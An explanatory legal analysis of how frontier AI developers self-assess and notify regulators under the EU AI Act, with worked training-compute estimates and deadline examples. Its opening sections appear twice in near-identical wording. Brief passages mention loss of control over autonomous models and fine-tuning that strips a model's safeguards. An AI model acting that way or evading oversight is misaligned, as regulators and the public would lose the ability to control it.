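# Developer self-assessment and notification duties for frontier AI models

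## What designation is, and why developers are asked to report first

Laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, tend to reserve their strictest duties for a small class of models or firms. Designation, in the broad sense, is the process of deciding which ones belong to that class. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and two American state laws signed in 2025 (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), the process starts with self-assessment, in which the developer determines whether it or its model meets the legal condition. The AI Act then requires the developer to report the result to the regulator, a step called notification.

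A firm about to train a large model has already reserved the chips and decided how big the model will be and how much data to train it on. From those plans it can estimate the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the firm can know before training starts whether its model will fall under the strictest rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros, which no firm would spend without a plan. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of these models, cannot see those plans. Unless the firm tells it, the office may not learn of the model until the day of release, and even then the compute figure may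 stay private.

### The AI Act's two tiers

The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test of training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The test allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.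 These duties also bind firms based outside the EU if they place the model on the EU market.

The Act calls upper-tier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). Systemic risks are, roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Upper-tier providers have all the lower tier's duties and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Lower-tier providers are exempt from some of the documentation if they release a model as open source, but upper-tier providers are not.

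Article 51(1) sets out two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the wording as amended up to 27 July 2026.

Point (a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not tie this standard to a fixed level of ability, so it rises as the best models improve. Because the standard is also hard to apply directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A provider may try to rebut this presumption but must supply the evidence.

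That threshold may no longer pick out the most advanced models. In early 2025, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. It also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

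A model falls under point (b) if the Commission decides that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the Act's scientific panel. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A model somewhat behind the state of the art can therefore qualify under point (b) if enough people depend on it.

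### Classification and designation

A model is automatically classified as a systemic-risk model as soon as it meets point (a), even if the Commission doesn't know about it. The provider's notification only reports this classification to the Commission, so a firm cannot avoid it by failing to notify.

Designation, in the Act's narrow sense, is a decision by the Commission that puts a model in the class. Article 51 uses "classified" for models that enter by either route, but the difference matters because it determines when the duties begin. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model enters under point (b) owes the upper-tier duties from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision, before which it had no way of knowing that its model was in the class.

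Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may also designate a model if it learns of one "of which it has not been notified". Suppose a model met point (a) in March, the provider sent nothing, and the Commission found out in September and designated it. On the guidelines' reading, the duties run from March. The September decision records a status the model already had, so the provider has been in breach for six months and could be fined. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

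### What the developer knows first

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship holds information that the other needs and cannot easily get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to AI policy: developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. Three kinds of knowledge matter most for designation.

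Planned compute is the simplest information to report, and the firm about to start training knows it before anyone else. Test results on unreleased models matter most for a model below the compute threshold, because measuring what it can do is the only way to tell whether it matches the most advanced models. Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can do that.

Models in internal use are the hardest for outsiders to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a company runs its most capable systems only internally, for instance to write code or speed up its own AI research. These systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. An internal research model, for example, may be able to read the company's code and launch training runs. Regulators can learn about a released model from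 user reports, outside research and press coverage, whatever the company discloses, but they have none of these sources for a model used only internally.

Kwon and Casper point out that this creates a circular problem for the regulator. It must show that the law covers a firm or its model before it can demand information from the firm, but it needs some of that information (training compute, capabilities, how the company uses the model) to show that the law applies. Their clearest example is an American federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the government request code, training data and model weights from covered developers but gives it no way to learn who they are.

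The AI Act is better placed than that bill, at least for models on the market. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the Commission can send binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models in either tier, so it does not first have to prove that a model belongs in the upper one. The position is less certain for a model that the company keeps to itself. The Commission's questions and answers limit the exception for purely internal use to models without systemic risk. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company, but they note that key boundaries remain untested. Even if the Act covers an internal model, the EU's voluntary code of practice ties the detailed report on the model's capabilities to its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers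 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers fill this gap by disclosing what their internal models can do, how they use them, and which safeguards and oversight they apply.

### The case for asking the developer, and the case against

Developers can report their compute with little extra work because they have to budget it anyway. The Commission's guidelines call the figure "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". A regulator would have to reconstruct it from whatever each firm had revealed about its hardware and data, and would have to do so for many firms to find the few that matter.

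Classification is also quick. Article 52 gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. A regulator that had to decide each case first would need to gather evidence, hear the firm and write reasons, while the model might already be on sale. Under classification, the duties start automatically and any dispute comes afterwards.

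The strongest reason, to my mind the one that would justify the arrangement even if it were neither cheap nor quick, is early warning.

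## What designation is, and why developers are asked to report first

Laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, tend to reserve their strictest duties for a small class of models or firms. Designation, in the broad sense, means deciding which ones belong to that class. The process starts with the developer under the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and two American state laws signed in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The developer determines whether it or its model meets the legal condition, which is called self-assessment. The AI Act then requires the developer to report the result to the regulator, which is called notification.

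A firm that is about to train a large model has already reserved the chips and decided how big the model will be and how much data to train it on. From those plans it can estimate the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that training will take, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the firm can know before training starts whether its model will fall under the strictest rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros, so firms plan it in advance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of these models, does not see these plans. Unless the firm tells it, the office may not learn of the model until the day of release, and even then the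 compute figure may stay private.

### The AI Act's two tiers

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The test allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech meets the test but is not general-purpose, because it can do only one task. The Act defines a provider as a firm that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy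 and publish a summary of the training content. These duties also apply to firms based outside the EU if they place the model on the EU market.

The Act's upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). Systemic risks are, roughly, risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced models. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Providers in this tier have the lower tier's duties and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Lower-tier providers are exempt from some of the documentation if they release the model as open source, but upper-tier providers are not.

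Article 51(1) sets out two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the wording as amended up to 27 July 2026.

Point (a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not tie this standard to a fixed level of ability, so it rises as the most advanced models improve. The standard is also hard to apply directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A provider may try to rebut this compute presumption, but must supply the evidence.

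That number may no longer identify the most advanced models well. In early 2025, the Commission wrote that a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

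A model meets point (b) if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the Act's scientific panel. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A model somewhat behind the state of the art can qualify this way if its reach is wide enough.

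### Classification and designation

A model automatically becomes a systemic-risk model as soon as it meets point (a), even if the Commission does not know about it. This is called classification. The provider's notification only informs the Commission that the model has been classified, so a provider cannot avoid classification by failing to notify.

Designation, in the Act's narrow sense, is a decision by the Commission that puts a model in the class. Article 51 uses "classified" for both routes into the class, but the difference matters because it determines when the duties begin to apply. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model enters under point (b) owes the upper-tier duties from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision.

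Under the procedure set out on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may also designate a systemic-risk model that it discovers without being notified. Suppose a model met point (a) in March, the provider did not notify the Commission, and the Commission found out in September and designated the model. As the guidelines read the Act, the provider's duties would run from March. The September decision would confirm the status the model already had, and the provider would have been in breach for months and could be fined. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

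### What the developer knows first

Information asymmetry exists when one party holds information that another needs and cannot easily get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to AI policy, noting that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but do not share much of this outside the company.

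The simplest example of information that developers have first is the amount of compute they plan to use for training. Another is the results of tests on unreleased models. These results matter most for a model below the compute threshold, because the only way to tell whether it matches the most advanced models is to measure what it can do. Until the model is public, only the developer and those it invites can test it.

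Models used only inside a company are the hardest for outsiders to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines highly capable systems that a company runs only internally, for instance to write code or speed up its own AI research. Such systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions. An internal research model, for example, may be able to read the company's code and launch training runs. Purely internal models also produce none of the user reports, outside research and press coverage that inform regulators about released models regardless of what the company discloses.

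Kwon and Casper point out that the regulator must show that the law covers a firm or model before it can demand information, but the facts that would show this (training compute, capabilities, how the company uses the model) are the ones it cannot yet demand. Their clearest example is an American federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the government request code, training data and model weights from covered developers but gives it no way to find out who they are.

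The AI Act is better placed than that bill, at least for models on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can send formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models, including those in the lower tier. It does not have to prove first that a model belongs in the upper tier.

It is less certain how the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission's questions and answers limit the exception for purely internal use to models without systemic risk. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company, though they note that key boundaries remain untested. However, the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, ties the detailed report on a model's capabilities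 to its placing on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, how staff use the models, and the safeguards and governance around them.

### The case for asking the developer, and the case against

A developer can report its compute with little extra work because it has to budget for it anyway, and the Commission's guidelines call the figure "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". A regulator would have to reconstruct the figure from whatever the firm had disclosed about its hardware and data, and would have to do this for many firms to find the few that matter.

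Classification is also faster than having a regulator decide each case first, because the duties start automatically and any dispute comes afterwards. A regulator deciding case by case would need to gather evidence, hear the firm and write reasons, and the model might be on sale by then. Article 52 gives a provider at most two weeks to report, counted from the day its model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it.

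No outside observer could give the AI Office early warning. The guidelines ask providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, and to notify the Office then if the estimate exceeds the threshold, so that it can start talking to the firm while the model is still in training. Kwon and Casper note that regulators in other high-risk fields expect information this early: drug companies submit trial protocols to the American Food and Drug Administration before testing, and nuclear plants have inspectors on site. An AI Act notification can also arrive before the product exists, but it contains essentially a compute figure and an account of how the provider reached it, which is far less than a trial protocol contains.

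However, a developer has an interest in concluding that its model falls short of the condition, because it then avoids evaluations, incident reports and a good deal of scrutiny. Where the rules leave room over which operations to count or which benchmark to trust, it can settle each doubt in its own favour without lying. It can also avoid having a result to report by never running a demanding test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, including claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding obligations depend on those declarations.

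The worry applies less to compute figures than to judgements about capability. A compute figure is calculated by a stated method, and someone with access to the firm's records could check it later. Whether a model matches the best in the world is much more a matter of judgement, so the developer's interest can influence the answer more. Commercial incentives may counter this, since a firm that advertises its model as the best available will struggle to tell the Commission that it is not among the most advanced. But those incentives are absent for a model the firm does not sell. The Act's remedy for a missing notification is also weaker for such a model, because the Commission can designate only a model it has become aware of.

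### Four designs

Legislators have also tried arrangements other than the AI Act's, which differ mainly in who decides the legal question and whether the firm has to wait for the decision.

| Design | What the firm does | Who decides that the rules apply | Must the firm wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator (AI Act) | Reports that its model meets or will meet the condition | The provider first; the Commission can correct it | No |
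| Decide for yourself and publish (California) | Judges whether it is covered, and publishes a safety framework if so | The developer | No |
| Report a number (EU platform law) | Reports how many users it has | The regulator, by designation | No |
| File and wait (merger control) | Files the details of a planned deal | The firm first; the regulator then rules on the deal | Yes, until clearance or the end of a waiting period |

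California's SB 53 requires the least of developers at the outset. It has no registration, so the state has to find out for itself which developers the law covers, whereas New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves. Under platform law, the firm reports only a count and does not decide whether it is covered, which helps if the count is honest and easy to define. Merger control adds a standstill, a ban on going ahead while the review is pending. Article 52 of the AI Act has no standstill, so a provider can keep training immediately after notifying.

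### The AI Act's timetable

Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the duties, and providers of systemic-risk models have had to notify the Commission. The Commission expected firms that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on that date, and intended to release it, to notify within two weeks. It could also designate models and rule on rebuttals from that date, but it had no power to enforce the duties or fine providers for another year.

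On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the powers to demand information, run its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines under the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule. High-risk systems are defined by their use and are a separate category from models with systemic risk. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

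The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler was closer to the event, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their upper-tier duties.

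## Estimating training compute and knowing when the deadline starts

Whether a provider owes those upper-tier duties usually depends on its model's training compute, which the provider estimates itself. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains how. When the guidelines first appeared, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* described them as a draft awaiting translation and formal adoption. The download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now offers them in all 24 official languages, still dated 18 July 2025, and lists no revised version.

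### What goes into the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. The Act's preamble mentions pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training that adapts the model afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces). The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which always includes compute that directly updates its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

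| Compute spent on | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the firm discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the firm merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
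| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the firm discards | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

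The guidelines count the compute used to generate discarded samples, but not the compute used in failed data-generation experiments. If a firm generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those ten. If an experiment in generating data fails and the firm trains on none of the output, it counts none of that compute, because the results informed its staff but not the model. The compute for a disappointing batch could therefore count in full or not at all, depending on whether the firm trained on any of it, and few people outside the firm could tell whether it had.

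Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger parent. The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total, but the compute the parent uses to generate private text for the smaller model to learn from does, because that text is synthetic data. A distilled model can therefore gain much of its parent's ability while its own total stays well below 10^25. The compute presumption then does not apply, and whether the model is covered depends on its measured capability.

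### Calculating from the hardware

Providers may choose any method, but the guidelines describe two. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is one chip's theoretical peak speed, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips actually achieve.

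Take a firm that plans to run 16,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip has a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12 operations), the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and the firm expects 40% utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so:

C = 16,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is more than three times the threshold, and no plausible error in the inputs would bring it below. At that rate, the run passes 10^25 on its nineteenth day.

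If the number of chips changes during training, the firm calculates each period separately and adds the results. Utilisation is harder to get right because the firm has to forecast it before the run. If the chips in this example reached 50% utilisation over the same 60 days, the true total would be a quarter higher than the estimate. The guidelines let the firm leave out repeated calculations, so it could overstate the total by including them in its utilisation figure.

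Choosing the wrong numerical precision for H can cause a larger error. Many chips run faster at lower precision, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A firm that trains in a low-precision format but uses the chip's slower, high-precision peak for H will underreport its compute.

### Calculating from the model

The second method works from the size of the model and the amount of data. In general, the firm multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each pass. For many large language models this simplifies to:

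C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the developer splits text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. The model performs about two to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters (the backward pass).

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

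C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the threshold. If the firm later spends another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on training, the total becomes 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the compute presumption applies.

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A firm that entered only 61 billion would understate D by a factor of 164.

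The formula is also meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Entering the full parameter count for such a model would overstate its compute, so its developer should count the operations per pass directly or use the hardware method.

The easiest thing to leave out is synthetic data, because 6 · P · D covers only the model's own training. Imagine that the 70-billion-parameter model learned partly from private text written by a separate model with 300 billion parameters. That model wrote 8 trillion tokens, of which the firm kept a tenth. Writing text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so the generation cost was:

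2 × (300 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the 6.3 × 10^24 for training gives 1.11 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the firm counted only the tenth it kept, it would get about 6.8 × 10^24 and conclude that it had nothing to report.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, probably raises the same problem. The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but the attempts are privately generated training data, so the rule on discarded samples seems to apply. Firms that use reinforcement learning heavily could miss much of their total compute if they relied on 6 · P · D alone. They can use the formula for pre-training and the hardware method for the rest.

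### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin exists mainly because providers have to estimate compute before training is complete.

Near the threshold, the margin is wide enough to change the answer. If a firm reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 30% higher:

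8.0 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate is acceptable, but the model may still be over the threshold, as with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a provider should notify if its estimate meets the threshold and keep monitoring if it does not. Notification therefore depends on the central estimate, and the guidelines do not call for firms in that range to notify. But the Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used, and the guidelines cannot change that. If the firm in the example recalculated after training and found 1.04 × 10^25, its model would have been in the upper tier since the total passed 10^25. Good records would help the firm show that it made the original estimate honestly, but they would not change the model's status.

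The margin also gives a firm some room to underestimate compute in its own favour. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the firm sets both utilisation and running time 10% too low, its estimate is about 9.7 × 10^24. That error is within the 30% margin, yet the model appears to be below the threshold. Doing this deliberately would break the "best judgement" condition, but proving intent would require the firm's internal forecasts. A firm whose estimate is above 7.7 × 10^24 would do well to refine it before relying on it.

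### When the two weeks start

For a planned training run, the two-week period in Article 52 almost always starts when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold, not when the model meets it. The Act's preamble explains that firms allocate their compute in advance, so they can know beforehand (the full passage is in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). The recital adds that early notice is especially important for models the provider plans to release as open source, because the necessary measures may be harder to put in place after release.

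If a provider's estimate before the large pre-training run meets the threshold, the two weeks to notify start on the date of the estimate. Suppose the firm in the 16,000-chip example completes its estimate on 2 March and starts training on 9 March. It must notify by 16 March, one week into the run. If it misread the rule and counted the two weeks from 27 March, when the chips reach 10^25 operations, it would file on 10 April, 25 days late.

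The guidelines leave little room for a firm to delay the deadline by not doing the calculation and then arguing that nothing had "become known". Under them, notification may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, which depends on what a competent firm would have worked out from its plans. The recital's point that providers are *able* to know supports this reading. No court has yet had to decide between it and a narrower one based only on what the firm actually knew.

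A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should still keep track of its actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model remains in development or use. Suppose a firm plans to train a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Midway through, the model is still improving, so the firm decides to continue to 12 trillion tokens, which raises the expected total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts when the firm makes that decision, even though training compute will not pass 10^25 FLOP until the model has processed about 11.1 trillion tokens.

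This deadline is easy to miss because the engineers who extend a run are rarely the people who file notifications. The simplest safeguard is to require a new compute estimate before anyone can approve the extra chips. If the firm had already set aside money and hardware for a likely extension, the Commission could argue that the firm could have foreseen crossing the threshold from the start.

### One model throughout its lifecycle

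The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run. The compute count therefore does not restart with each new version. Any further development by the provider, or by another company on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025) describes the Commission's April 2025 draft, under which a provider would have created a new model if it modified its own model using more than a third of the original compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and shows that the Commission dropped this rule for a provider's own later training.

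If the 70-billion-parameter model goes on sale at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and receives another 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training over the following year, it enters the upper tier while already on the market. Renaming the later version doesn't change this. Neither does starting a new pre-training run from the old parameters, because the compute used to produce them counts towards the new total.

A provider might argue that training after the first release doesn't count, because the recital on cumulative compute refers to work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The Commission could answer that each updated version has its own deployment, and that the training came before it. I find the Commission's answer more convincing, since otherwise a firm could release a weak early version and do most of the training afterwards without counting it, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

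It is also unclear how smaller versions are classified. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines mean that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose if the larger one met the test. By the same reasoning, a provider's distilled version of its own systemic-risk model would also be a systemic-risk model. But the annex excludes the parent model's training compute from the count, which suggests that the distilled version would not be. A provider with such a model would be unwise to rely on the compute figure alone.

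### Firms that modify another firm's model

Under the guidelines, an independent company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects only exceptional cases to reach this level, so ordinary fine-tuning stays well below it.

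To apply the test, the modifier needs to know the original model's compute, which its provider may never have disclosed. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Limit if the modifier knows the original compute | Limit if it cannot find or estimate it |
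|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Lower-tier model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The test is usually stricter for a company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the model it is modifying. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model in the table does not become its provider if it knows the original training compute, because it has used only a sixth of that amount. If the company cannot find or estimate the original compute, the same work makes it the provider of a systemic-risk model, and it must notify the Commission. A modifier should therefore ask the original provider for the figure before starting. If the number of parameters and the amount of training data are public, the modifier can often estimate the compute itself with 6 · P · D.

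If the original model is in the lower tier, the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need only cover the modifier's changes. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the upper-tier duties.

The one-third test can also leave a model that no company clearly has to report. For example, one company might train a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the upper-tier threshold, and another might add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31% of the original. The combined total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold. But the second company added less than a third, so it is not a provider under the test, and the original provider did not do the extra training. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the test is only indicative.

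Technology's Legal Edge raises a different objection, that even modest fine-tuning can change what a model can do. For instance, well-chosen training might remove a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of its original training compute.

It can also be hard to tell who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the provider usually keeps the parameters on its own servers, and the guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the answers to common questions that the AI Office later published make responsibility depend on both how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

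### Models that never reach the EU market

The rules are least clear for a company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and intends to keep it for its own staff. The company calculates training compute the same way, but it may be unsure whether it has to notify anyone.

The argument that it does not is based on the text of the Act. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as regulating only models placed on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) discusses the Act's separate exclusion for models developed and used solely for scientific research.

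The Commission, however, interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Under its guidelines, a company that runs a model only in-house has still placed it on the market if that use is essential to something the company sells or supplies to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission also holds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. But that position comes from a recital in the Act's preamble, which can guide a court's reading of the Act though it cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

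Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market therefore depends heavily on how it is used. If a company uses one to screen job applicants in the EU, that use affects people's rights, and the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in the EU may well be essential to that product. The case is much weaker for a model that staff outside the EU use only to test research ideas, and I doubt the present text covers it.

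The two-week deadline can fall long before a firm places its model on the market. In August 2025 the Commission called for notifications from firms that intended to release their models, so a firm with no such plan could argue that the deadline had not started. If it later decided to release the model, the two weeks would run from that decision at the latest, since the compute would already be over the threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to establish when the firm had decided, so a firm that thinks release is at all likely would be safer notifying when it plans the training run.

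## Judging capabilities when a model is below the compute threshold

A model can be one of the best in the world even if its developer estimates that training used well below 10^25 FLOP. Better training methods, cleaner data and distillation can make a model more capable without adding much training compute. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by what a model can do, so an efficient model that matches the most advanced ones may still belong in the systemic-risk category. It is less clear whether its developer must notify the European Commission, because the Act and the Commission's guidelines point to different answers.

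### Whether the developer must notify

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The 10^25 FLOP figure appears only in Article 51(2), as a reason to presume that a model has those capabilities. On this reading, a developer whose model matches the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP must also notify within two weeks. The European Commission's summary above Article 52 on its website supports this reading by describing the trigger as "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", though the summary has no legal force.

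The European Commission's guidelines are narrower, requiring notification when a model meets a requirement "leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities. According to footnotes 6 and 7, only two such requirements exist for now. One is the 10^25 compute threshold. The other covers a company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original compute. The Commission can add to the list only by adopting a delegated act, which amends or supplements a law under a power granted by that law. On this reading, the developer of an efficient model that meets neither requirement doesn't have to notify the Commission, however capable the model is. The Commission's FAQ also ties notification to the compute threshold, and Mishcon de Reya's copy of Recital 112 similarly refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption".

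The wording of the articles favours the capability reading. Article 52(1) does not refer to the compute presumption, though it could have. A presumption is also only one way to establish a fact, and the fact can be true without it. If only compute could bring a model under point (a), the references there to capabilities, indicators and benchmarks would be unnecessary.

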